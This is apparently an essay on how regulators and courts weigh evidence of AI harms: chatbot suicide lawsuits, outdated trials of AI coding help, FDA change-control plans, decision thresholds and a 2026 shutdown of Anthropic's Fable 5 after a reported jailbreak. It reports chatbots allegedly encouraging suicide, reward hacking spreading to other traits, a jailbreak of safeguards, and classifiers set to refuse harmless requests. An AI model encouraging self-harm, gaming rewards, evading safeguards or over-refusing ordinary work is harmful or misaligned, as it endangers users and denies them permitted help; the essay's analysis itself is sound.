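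Chatbot cases have an advantage over cancer cases because a chat log may contain every word the product output, with the time, whereas benzene leaves no record of what it did inside a worker's body. A jury can read what a person believed before and after a conversation. The log can help either side, since it may also show that the person was in crisis before the chatbot produced anything harmful.

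The law doesn't require a chatbot to be the only cause of a harm. Hill thought that most diseases probably have several causes, and Montag and Becker (2026), in *Is generative AI use causing mental health problems?*, say the same of mental illness. In California, where people have brought many of the suits against OpenAI, a product generally need only have been a substantial factor in the harm. This matters for people who were already ill. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a suit by a man with bipolar disorder who says that ChatGPT worsened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. He doesn't have to show that ChatGPT caused his disorder, but he does have to distinguish the harm it added from the harm his illness would have caused anyway.

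### The leading cases

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son. She alleged that he had become dependent on a chatbot and that it had encouraged his suicide in their last exchange. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech. The parties settled in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the death.

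The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT endorsed his suicidal thinking over months of conversation. In November, OpenAI responded that ChatGPT did not cause his death. It said he had experienced suicidal thoughts for years before using the product, and that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. The company's defence is partly an argument about reverse causation, applied to one person rather than a population.

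More suits followed in 2026. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports on one from a mother who blames the chatbot's design for her daughter's death. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents people suing AI companies, announced three more against OpenAI in San Francisco, one over the death of a 15-year-old. These are allegations, and lawyers choose the strongest cases to bring, so the number of suits does not show how common the harm is.

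The suits could still help epidemiologists, because plaintiffs can ask a court to make a company hand over internal documents. Lawsuits against the tobacco industry made millions of pages public in the 1990s. An AI company's records of how often its users were in crisis, before and after each change to its model, would be more useful than anything researchers have now, but a settlement usually keeps such records private.

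## When the system changes before the study ends

Court cases and careful studies both take years. If researchers need 18 months to run and publish a study, a developer that replaces its model every four months will have replaced it four times before anyone reads the results.

Both numbers are realistic. The study of teenage depression that Parikh and colleagues propose would follow people for 12 months, and analysis and peer review would add to that. Even the one-off survey that Perlis and colleagues ran in spring 2025 wasn't published until 2026. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.1 in August, Opus 4.5 in November and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, about three months apart on average. At that pace, an 18-month study would be six versions behind by the time it was published.

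A trial of AI in diagnosis shows how quickly medical evidence about a model can become outdated. In December 2023, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 American doctors a set of difficult cases and randomly chose which of them could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The trial was published in October 2024, five months after OpenAI released the newer GPT-4o, and OpenAI removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT in April 2025.

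### Two trials of AI and programmers

The best-documented case of evidence going out of date concerns how much AI speeds up programming. Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly selected which ones they could use AI for. When allowed AI, they mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Domenic Denicola, who took part, gives the total as 246 tasks. He worked on jsdom, an attempt to reproduce most of a web browser's engine. A developer with years of experience on code like that may have a great deal of knowledge that a model lacks.

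Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a plausible range from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had cut it by 20%. METR published the result in July 2025, very fast for a randomised trial, and put "Early-2025 AI" in the title. Anthropic had already released its next generation of models in May.

METR (2026) describes a second trial, which began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. It covered more than 800 tasks.

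| Group | Change in time per task with AI | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR doesn't trust the new figures, mainly because AI had become too useful for people to give up. Some developers refused to join the study because they would have to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people.

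Researchers can miss most of an effect if participants hold tasks back from the trial. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI cuts 70 of them to nine hours each and the other 30 to two. Using AI for everything would take 70 × 9 + 30 × 2 = 690 hours instead of 1,000, a saving of 31%. If the developer keeps the 30 tasks that AI speeds up most out of the trial, the measured saving will be only 10%.

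Developers were also less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If the abandoned tasks were the slow ones, work without AI looks quicker than it was. Some developers let an AI agent run while they did something else, so they struggled to say how long a task had taken. Some also wrote better code or more documentation in one condition than in the other, which completion time doesn't measure.

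METR thinks that developers probably did work faster with AI by early 2026, but that its data are only very weak evidence of how much. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the data suggest "material acceleration". The figures alone don't establish that, because both ranges in the second trial include no effect, and a slowdown of between 2% and 9% would fit the returning developers' results in both trials. The argument for a real speed-up depends on the direction of the bias, for which METR has stronger evidence because the developers themselves explained which tasks they had left out.

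Surveys are easier to run than trials. In a survey published in May 2026, METR (2026) found that respondents thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. March 2025 falls in the middle of the trial that found a slowdown. The survey asked about value rather than speed, and mostly asked different people, so the two results don't strictly conflict. But developers in the trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. METR's own staff, who knew this, reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey.

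METR is considering shorter experiments with better pay, tasks that it sets itself, and randomly assigning developers, rather than tasks, to work with or without AI. Assigning developers would stop them from picking tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part. METR doesn't list the option of comparing a new model with the previous one, as medical researchers do with treatments when it would be unethical to withhold a good existing one. But this comparison would show only what the new model adds to the old one, while marginal risk is measured against having no AI.

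Studies of harm will probably have the same difficulty, though this is an inference. As chatbots spread, people who never use them will become rarer and less like everyone else, which will make them a less useful comparison group.

### Why flu vaccines don't need a new trial every year

Influenza viruses change so quickly that nobody could test each year's vaccine properly before people need it. The WHO recommends strains for the northern hemisphere in February, and vaccination starts around September. A trial of whether the new version prevents flu would have to run through the winter, and the WHO would choose the next year's strains before it finished.

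Regulators ask a manufacturer to show once that its flu vaccine works, and then let the manufacturer change the strains. The FDA doesn't require a new clinical trial if the manufacturing process stays the same. European regulators used to require a small trial each year, in about 100 people, to check that the new version raised antibodies, but they dropped this requirement in the mid-2010s. The FDA has also approved entirely new flu vaccines based on the antibodies they produced, on condition that the company later confirmed that the vaccine prevented illness. Antibodies are a fairly well-understood surrogate for protection. In the standard test, people whose blood still blocks the virus's effect on red blood cells after a 40-fold dilution have roughly half the usual risk of infection.

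Researchers then check each winter how well the vaccine is working by comparing vaccination rates among patients who test positive for flu and patients with similar symptoms who test negative. In good years, vaccination cuts the risk of a doctor's visit for flu by 40–60%. In the winter of 2014–15, the main virus had changed after the WHO chose the vaccine strains, and vaccination cut the risk by 19% in the United States. Regulators accept an occasional bad year because testing each new vaccine more thoroughly would take so long that the virus would have changed by the time the vaccine was ready.

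They can accept it because only the viral proteins in the vaccine change. The dose, the manufacturing process and the way it protects people stay the same. When Moderna wanted to make a flu vaccine with mRNA instead, it ran an efficacy trial in about 40,000 adults.

By this standard, a new AI model is usually closer to a new manufacturing process than to a new strain, though this comparison is an inference. Retraining can alter everything a model does, including things nobody meant to change. AI also has no equivalent of the antibody test, a quick measurement known to correlate with safety in use. A correction to a filter outside the model is more like a strain change, because the developer can say what changed and what didn't.

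### Change plans for medical AI

The FDA has a similar arrangement for AI in medical devices. Since December 2022, US law has let the agency approve a manufacturer's planned changes along with the device itself. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains that a plan should have three parts: a description of each change, a protocol for making and testing it, and an assessment of its benefits and risks. (FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 with the same three parts.)

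Suppose a company sells software that checks photographs for skin cancer, and wants to retrain it twice a year on pictures from more clinics. In the plan, the company would promise to test each new version on pictures the software has never been given, mostly from clinics that supplied none of the training data. It would also set a pass mark in advance, for instance that the new version must miss no more cancers than the old one on any skin colour. A version that passes can go straight to doctors. If the company also wants the software to assess burns, which the plan doesn't mention, it will probably need to go back to the FDA.

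Plans can cover software that updates itself automatically. But if a company departs from its plan, its device can become illegal to sell, and the FDA may seize it. The law also limits gradual drift. A rival that claims its product is equivalent to the skin cancer software must compare that product with the version the FDA cleared, without any changes made under the plan. The rival can use a later version only if the FDA has cleared that version too.

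The pass mark is the most valuable part, since the manufacturer has to choose it before seeing the results. The approach only works for changes that somebody can describe in advance, though. The maker of a frontier model often can't say what the next one will be able to do. It could write a plan for patching filters or updating the model's knowledge of recent events, but not for the arrival of an ability that surprises everyone. (Applying change plans to frontier models is an inference.)

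Many new medical products also depend on a foundation model, a general-purpose model that another company trains and updates. A change plan is of little use if the manufacturer doesn't know that the model has changed. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. According to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026), the FDA makes the device manufacturer responsible for evaluating the finished product, and asks how manufacturers could detect and respond to changes in a model they don't control.

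FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which is for discussion and doesn't change any policy, describes an approach modeled on how doctors qualify. Before reaching patients, a device might take standard tests and then have its competence confirmed in a clinical evaluation, with monitoring after release in proportion to the risk. The agency also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for better monitoring afterward.

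### Collecting the evidence after release

The agency has already begun to make that trade in a pilot scheme. FDA's *Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2025) invites manufacturers to supply digital devices for certain chronic conditions, including diabetes, high blood pressure, depression and anxiety, before the FDA has authorised the devices for that use. MedTech Dive reports that the scheme includes some generative AI products, though it isn't limited to them.

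The FDA expects to accept up to about ten American manufacturers in each of four clinical areas. A device must not pose a potentially serious risk, and a clinician must supervise the treatment. The manufacturer collects data on how patients do, sends the FDA interim reports, perhaps every six months, and later applies for authorisation in the normal way. In return, the FDA agrees not to enforce certain rules in the meantime. FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* says these might include the rules on informed consent and ethics committees.

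The first participant, in July 2026, was the glucose sensor company Dexcom. FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) says the agency hasn't yet evaluated whether the devices in the pilot work for these uses. By 21 August the pilot had four participants, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA’s digital device pilot*. One of them, Limbic, has an AI voice agent that gives cognitive behavioural therapy to Medicare patients with significant depression or anxiety.

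The manufacturer still has the burden of proof, but the proof isn't due until after patients have started using the product. That is reasonable for low-risk products that change quickly, since the data will at least describe the product as people use it. The notice calls for performance goals and a statistical plan but doesn't require a comparison group, which is a serious weakness for a treatment like Limbic's. Many depressed people improve without treatment, so a good average result might have little to do with the voice agent. A six-month report could also mix results from two versions of a model unless the company records which version each patient used.

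Britain may go further in the same direction. Its medical device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), set up an independent commission in 2025, which reported on 10 September 2026. Under the commission's main proposal, the MHRA would first allow a new model only under close supervision and tight limits, then authorise it more fully once it had done well in real use. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares this to the L-plates on British learner drivers' cars. The commission also wants monitoring throughout a device's life, a public way to look up safety problems with a particular device, and stronger enforcement powers.

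HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* quotes the commission's view that current rules suit products that are "more static" and easier to assess at one point in time. The commission wants the MHRA to be able to authorise planned changes in advance, as the FDA does. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Post Market Surveillance and PCCPs Simulation Report* says that the agency supports plans for such changes, but that UK regulations don't yet formally provide for them. The NHS's *Exploring the future of medical device regulation with the MHRA's AI Airlock* describes an experiment with one of these plans for a tool based on a large language model.

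None of this is policy yet. MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) says that a government response will follow. One clear advantage of the L-plate proposal over the American pilot is that a product would get wider authorisation in stages as the evidence came in. But unlike a learner driver, a model can be replaced halfway through the supervised period, and the regulator will then have to decide whether the new model starts the period again.

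### Which findings last

Some findings still hold when a new model arrives. If researchers show that a weak model can do something dangerous, they have good evidence that stronger models can too, because one success proves that the task is within reach of this kind of system. They learn much less about the next model by showing that the current one behaves well. If a model fails at a task, they learn only that this model didn't manage it when tested in this way.

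Reassuring findings have not held up well so far. Newer evidence has superseded both the early studies of AI help with biological weapons and Bengio and colleagues' finding that AI had not carried out any known cyberattack from start to finish, though these findings may well have been right at the time. A finding that a model is dangerous often stays true even if no later model has the same ability, because anyone who has downloaded the original can keep using it.

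There are exceptions to the rule about dangerous abilities. A developer can deliberately leave knowledge out of a model. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed texts about dangerous biology from the training data of some small models. The models did much worse on questions about the subject, even after extensive further training designed to teach it to them, and did about as well as before on other subjects. They could still use such information if someone included it in their input. Risk can also fall while the hazard remains, because a model that can exploit a software flaw can't use that flaw to harm anyone who has fixed it.

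The rule is weaker still for tendencies, meaning what a model is inclined to do rather than what it can do. Developers rarely train a model to be less capable, but they often train it to behave differently. For example, a later OpenAI model was more likely than GPT-4o to challenge users' delusions. A bad tendency in one model is therefore a reason to test the next model for it, but only moderate evidence that the next model will share it.

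Some good results do carry over to a new version, most obviously when safety depends on something outside the model. If a system has no connection to the internet, a more capable version won't have one either unless somebody installs it. Evidence that a model is very far from a dangerous ability can also give some reassurance about its immediate successor, though only for a limited time.

A long series of well-behaved models is only limited evidence that the next one will behave well. If ten versions in a row have passed a test, then by the reasoning behind the rule of three, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is the p for which (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05, or about 26%. The record is therefore consistent with one new version in four failing. This calculation also assumes that the next version comes from the same population as the first ten, but it may be larger and trained in a new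 way.

### Methods, mechanisms and trends

Goh's scores for GPT-4 are now mostly of historical interest, but the trial also found that doctors who had the tool did no better than doctors without it, although the tool alone outscored both groups. That finding is about how people use advice, so a better model wouldn't necessarily change it. Nor would a better model necessarily change METR's finding that developers misjudged their own speed. By 2026 the 19% slowdown was out of date, but the misjudgment was still a good reason to doubt that year's survey answers.

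Knowing a mechanism helps for a similar reason. If MacDiarmid and colleagues are right that a model that learns to cheat also takes on a cheater's other traits, this should hold for any model that learns by trial and error on tasks where cheating is rewarded, whatever its name or size. The explanation would stop being useful if developers began to train models in a very different way.

Methods last longer than results, since researchers can put the same tasks to every new model, but methods eventually stop working too. METR's design failed within a year because developers wouldn't work without AI. A test stops being useful when every model gets full marks or when models learn to recognise it. Researchers replacing a test need to run the old and new versions on the same models for a while, or they can't tell whether a change in scores comes from the models or the test. That requires access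 to old models. In 2025 Anthropic promised that, for as long as it exists, it will keep a copy of every model it has released to the public, but keeping copies doesn't by itself let outsiders test them.

Trends can help predict what models that don't exist yet will be able to do. In March 2025, METR estimated that the length of software task a leading model could complete half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need, had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and closer to every four months from 2024. A regulator could use such a trend to set an expiry date for a reassuring result, though this use is an inference. Suppose a dangerous task would take an expert 32 hours and the best model can manage two-hour tasks. Closing that gap would take four doublings, or 28 months at the slower pace and 16 at the faster one. The regulator should choose a date well before either,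 because an attacker who can keep trying could use a model that succeeds less than half the time.

Identifying a trend requires several measurements made in the same way. METR's two trials don't establish a trend, because the developers, the pay and the choice of tasks all changed between them.

### When to test again

Repeating every study for every version would be impossible, and correcting a spelling mistake in a model's instructions should not require a new trial with human volunteers. Before the first release, a regulator and developer could agree on a list of triggers for repeating studies, as the FDA does with pass marks. The list below is an inference from the cases above.

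| Trigger | What to test again |
|---|---|
| The developer retrains the model | Everything about how it behaves, starting with refusals of dangerous requests |
| The model gets new tools, more time to work unattended or a new group of users | Dangerous abilities that the change could bring within reach |
| A score on a quick test passes a level fixed in advance | The same ability in a slower and more realistic test, with human volunteers if necessary |
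| Somebody finds a better way to get results out of an existing model | Every earlier finding that the model couldn't do something |
| Incidents become more common than the developer predicted | The claim behind that prediction |
| The expiry date passes | Any reassuring result that nothing else has caused anyone to check |

The fourth trigger is easy to overlook because the model itself stays the same. An attacker who gives a year-old model better instructions and software may get it to do things it failed to do in its original tests.

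The quick tests keep costs down because the developer needs to run the expensive study only when the test results change. A small change should be enough to trigger it, because an unnecessary study costs money, whereas skipping a necessary one may let a dangerous model through.

All of this depends on people knowing that a model has changed. A hospital whose software relies on another company's model may not know that it has changed since last week. Developers could give every version a permanent label, warn customers before replacing it and keep the old version available long enough for them to test the new one. Some already do much of this for business customers. Keeping old versions available would also let researchers finish a study on the model they started with.

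## How much proof is enough

A regulator should want stronger evidence before it orders a ban than before it orders a test. An unnecessary test wastes some money, but wrongly taking a product off the market can seriously harm its users and its maker. How much stronger the evidence should be depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do.

### The decision threshold

Let p be the probability that a product is too dangerous to allow, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a missed harm. If a regulator allows the product, it makes a mistake with probability p, so the expected cost is p × M. If it restricts the product, the expected cost is (1 − p) × F. Restriction is the better choice when

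p × M > (1 − p) × F,

which rearranges to

p > F ÷ (F + M).

If a missed harm is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the regulator should restrict a product once the probability that it is harmful passes 1 ÷ (1 + 19), or 5%, which means restricting some products that are probably safe. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, which matches the "more likely than not" standard in the benzene ruling. Criminal courts treat the false alarm as the worse mistake. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Taken literally, that makes a wrongful conviction ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, and puts the threshold for conviction at 10 ÷ 11, or about 91%.

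The formula assumes that a restriction would prevent all of the harm. If it would prevent only a share r, the threshold becomes F ÷ (F + r × M). For example, if half the users of a banned product would switch to an equally dangerous foreign one, the 5% threshold rises to about 9.5%. If 99% would switch, it rises to 84%.

The threshold also depends on whose costs are counted. Suppose a false alarm would cost a company $10 million and a missed harm would cost society $190 million, of which the company would pay a tenth. The company's threshold is 10 ÷ (10 + 19), or about 34%, while society's is 10 ÷ (10 + 190), or 5%. An honest company could therefore release a product that an honest regulator would hold back, even if they agreed about the evidence.

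Hill reached much the same view without a formula. At the end of the 1965 lecture that set out his nine viewpoints, he wrote that the proof needed depends on the action. Slight evidence might be enough to restrict a drug for morning sickness, because a mistaken restriction would do little harm. Fair evidence might justify replacing a factory oil that probably causes cancer. But he wanted very strong evidence before making people give up cigarettes or burn a household fuel they disliked.

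### Irreversible harm, waiting and disputed odds

Irreversibility raises the cost of a missed harm, which lowers the threshold for acting. Suppose a false alarm costs $20 million and a dangerous product does $10 million of damage a month. If the regulator can notice the damage and stop it after six months, a missed harm costs $60 million, and the regulator should act when the probability that the product is dangerous exceeds 25%. If nobody can stop the damage and it continues for 50 years, a missed harm costs $6 billion and the threshold falls to about 0.3%.

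Restrictions can also do irreversible harm, for example when a patient dies waiting for a drug. So irreversibility lowers the proof needed to restrict something only if the harm from wrongly allowing it would be harder to undo than the harm from wrongly restricting it.

The formula stops being useful when the possible harm is practically unlimited. Someone who counts human extinction as a million times worse than a false alarm would set the threshold for acting at about one in a million, and no existing evidence can show whether the probability of losing control of AI exceeds that. An opponent of restrictions could also claim a one-in-a-million chance that restricting AI would keep somebody from stopping a deadly pandemic.

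Waiting can be better than either allowing or banning a product if it brings information. Suppose a permanent ban on a safe product would cost $10 million, a missed harm would cost $190 million, and the probability that the product is dangerous is 4%. This is below the 5% threshold, so a regulator that has to make a final decision today should allow the product, at an expected cost of 0.04 × $190 million, or $7.6 million. But if a three-month delay would cost $1 million and a test in that time would settle the question, delay is the best choice, as it would be at any probability between about 0.5% and 90%. (Above 90%, an immediate ban would cost less on average.) Even if the test would miss half of all dangerous products, the expected cost of waiting would be about $4.8 million.

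A temporary restriction therefore needs less proof than a permanent one, but only if someone uses the time to learn something. Rare side effects may show up only when many people use a product. In that case, the regulator would learn more from a limited release than from a delay.

People may also disagree about the probability itself, and the decision can then depend on which reasonable method is used to average their estimates. Suppose one expert puts p at 1%, another puts it at 20%, and the threshold is 5%. The simple average is 10.5%, which is above the threshold and supports restriction. Some forecasters prefer to take the geometric mean of the odds. Odds of 1 to 99 and 1 to 4 then average to about 1 to 20, or a probability of 4.8%, which is below the threshold and supports allowing the product.

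Another approach is to compare how much worse each decision could turn out to be than the alternative. With the same costs, allowing the product is $30 million worse on average than banning it if the more worried expert is right. Banning it is only $8 million worse if the less worried expert is right, so this approach favours restriction. But if nobody can narrow the probability at all, it favours restriction whenever a missed harm costs more than a false alarm, which amounts to putting the burden of proof on the company.

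### How strict drug trials should be

Economists have used this kind of reasoning to ask whether the FDA demands too much proof. The usual standard gives a useless drug a 2.5% chance of passing a trial. This is a different probability from p in the formula above, which is the chance that a particular product is dangerous, but the harm from each kind of mistake should still determine how strict the standard is. Approving a useless drug exposes patients to side effects without helping them, while rejecting a good one leaves them with the disease.

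*Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) estimated these costs from American data on the death and disability each disease causes, then looked for the standard with the lowest expected cost. In the working-paper version, that standard was 27.9% for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and was treated as having no existing therapy. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, it was a little over 1%, so the usual 2.5% is too lenient. A similar calculation for a device to treat heart failure gave 3.2%, close to the usual standard.

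The direction of these results is convincing, but the exact numbers are less so. If only 100 of 1,000 drugs tested for pancreatic cancer worked, a 27.9% standard would pass about 250 of the 900 useless ones. Even if every working drug also passed, more than 70% of the approved drugs would be useless, and doctors would have trouble telling which ones. Approving weak drugs might also give companies less reason to look for better ones.

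The equivalent for AI would be a different standard of proof for each hazard and each remedy, though this is an inference. A developer might need only weak evidence to add a filter but strong evidence to withdraw a model.

### The precautionary principle

European Union law comes closest to stating a general rule for acting under uncertainty. The EU's founding treaties require its environmental policy to be "based on the precautionary principle" but don't define the phrase. The EU's 2002 food law is more specific. If an assessment finds possible harm to health but the science remains uncertain, the authorities may take provisional measures while they seek better information. The measures must be proportionate and restrict trade no more than necessary, and the authorities must review them within a reasonable time. Under European Commission guidance from 2000, they should also examine the costs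 and benefits of acting and of not acting.

The leading case concerned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to animal feed to promote growth. The EU banned this use in 1998 because resistant bacteria might pass from animals to people, although its own scientific committee had not found an immediate risk. The manufacturer, Pfizer, challenged the ban in court and lost in 2002. The judges held that a purely hypothetical risk can't justify a ban, but that the authorities don't have to wait for proof that the danger is real and serious. The range between these two limits is wide, and the court did not quantify how much proof is needed within it.

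Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, made the best-known objection to the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). In its strong form, the principle forbids any action that might cause serious harm. But both regulating and doing nothing might cause serious harm, so the principle forbids every option. Refiners who took lead out of petrol, for example, replaced it with an additive that polluted groundwater. Sunstein thinks people overlook this problem because they notice vivid new dangers and ignore the less obvious dangers of the remedy.

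Defenders reply that EU law doesn't adopt the strong form of the precautionary principle. It requires proportionate measures and an examination of costs, so it doesn't forbid everything. The philosopher Daniel Steel has argued that the principle also applies to precautions themselves, which rules out any remedy whose dangers would justify a precaution against it. Sunstein himself accepts a narrower version for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

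This is a good answer to the charge that the principle is incoherent, but it also makes the principle much weaker, because the authorities still have to compare costs and probabilities, and the law doesn't specify the threshold. The most useful part is the requirement that measures be provisional, since a temporary restriction is often justified at a probability of harm too low to justify a permanent one.

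### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Critics of precaution say that it leads to many false alarms. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner tried to count them in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007). They searched the literature and interviewed experts on regulation, and found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. Only four met their definition of one. In most of the others, they thought the risk was real or the science was still unsettled.

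Two of the researchers, Hansen and Tickner, reported the results again for the European Environment Agency in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. It lists the four false alarms as swine flu, saccharin, food irradiation and a fungus that attacks maize. The swine flu case did the most harm to health. In 1976 the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came, and some of them developed a form of paralysis.

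Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomes the review's attempt to measure false alarms but objects that its criteria for classifying cases were questionable, and that it labelled highly uncertain risks as "real" without any demonstrated harm. If cases don't count as false alarms while the science is unsettled, then doing fewer studies will lower the number of false alarms counted. Once a regulator has banned something, researchers and companies also have less reason to find out whether it was safe.

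The sample can't be used to estimate the rate of false alarms either, because all 88 cases had already drawn complaints, and nobody knows how many justified restrictions drew none. The review is good evidence that critics' favourite examples are often poor ones, but it doesn't show that precaution rarely goes wrong.

Counting false alarms doesn't by itself show whether regulators are too cautious. Suppose a restriction is justified once a product has a 5% chance of being dangerous, and a regulator restricts ten products that each have a 10% chance. On average, nine of the ten restrictions will be false alarms, yet each was the right decision at the time. A regulator that almost never raised a false alarm in such cases would probably be acting too late.

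### When developers could not rule out danger

In 2025 several AI developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would give serious help to someone making a biological weapon. Anthropic did so with Claude Opus 4 in May. In July OpenAI applied its safeguards for "high" biological capability to ChatGPT agent, a product that can browse the web and carry out tasks, although it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm. Google added protections to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in August, after the model reached an early-warning level in testing.

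These decisions fit the formula well, though applying it to them is an inference. A filter that blocks questions about dangerous pathogens barely affects most users, while helping someone start an epidemic could kill millions of people, so very little evidence is needed to justify adding the filter. Cancelling the release would have been a much greater loss, and none of the three companies thought its evidence justified this.

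"Cannot rule out" is an incomplete standard. No finite set of tests can rule out every danger, so a company has to say in advance which results would be good enough. It also has to decide how effective the safeguards must be, which can matter more than whether to have them.

AI companies' policies differ on how much proof is enough. OpenAI's April 2025 framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company releases a model with high capability. At the next level, "critical", it also requires safeguards during development. Google reviews a safety case before release. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on its own if it could not make a model safe enough, and put more weight on published safety goals and regular risk reports. Each company decides whether it has met its own standard.

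Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests about hacking, to also block some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic made this "safety margin" larger for Claude Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It expected the extra refusals to frustrate users, but preferred them to the mistake of letting more harmful requests through.

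### Voluntary review, then a shutdown

In June 2026 the US government made a much more drastic decision about the same model. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that set up a voluntary review of the most advanced models before release. Officials were to develop classified tests of how well models can hack, and the director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order says that nothing in this part authorises a compulsory licence or approval for new models.

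Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the administration had discussed mandatory reviews, and that Trump postponed an earlier version of the order in May because he feared it would weaken the American lead over China. According to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), that draft would reportedly have asked for up to 90 days of access, and the final order does not mention what would happen to a developer that declined to take part.

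On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it to find and fix security flaws. Two days later Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards.

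On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known use of export controls of this kind.

The public could see very little of the evidence. The government published none, and Amazon would not discuss its report. The public's information came from Anthropic, unnamed sources and posts on X by David Sacks, a White House adviser. Axios's *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports on both sides. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, sets out Sacks's version, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* gives the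 company's.

| Question | The administration's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| How serious was the jailbreak? | It opened up abilities that threatened national security. | It was narrow, and produced results that other public models could match. |
| What happened before the order? | Officials spent hours asking the company to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. | Officials gave it 90 minutes to take the models down and no details of the threat. |
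| What was the evidence? | A warning from a trusted partner of both sides | Only "verbal evidence" from the government, and a report that the company believed was behind the order |

There may have been further evidence. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a source who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Albergotti could not establish how the officials had learned this, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised it in their talks about the jailbreak and the export controls.

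Anthropic later tested the Amazon findings on other models and found that several weaker ones could identify the same software flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. But Katie Moussouris, a security specialist to whom the company showed the report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the research. She said the researchers had asked the kind of questions that people defending a system would ask.

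If Anthropic's tests were right, the jailbreak added almost no risk, because attackers could have used other models. Restricting Fable would have prevented very little harm, so the government would have needed to be nearly certain of the danger to justify a restriction. (This use of the formula is an inference.) A better argument for the government is that it didn't yet know how much risk the jailbreak added. Anthropic itself had described Mythos as too dangerous for general release, so a way around Fable's safeguards could have been very serious. A few days' pause while experts checked the report might have been worthwhile even at a low probability of harm. But the pause lasted more than two weeks, and the government never described it as a temporary measure with a date for review.

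### How access returned

On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also refused harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic says government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and thought both extraordinarily strong, which makes it harder to tell what had been wrong with the old ones.

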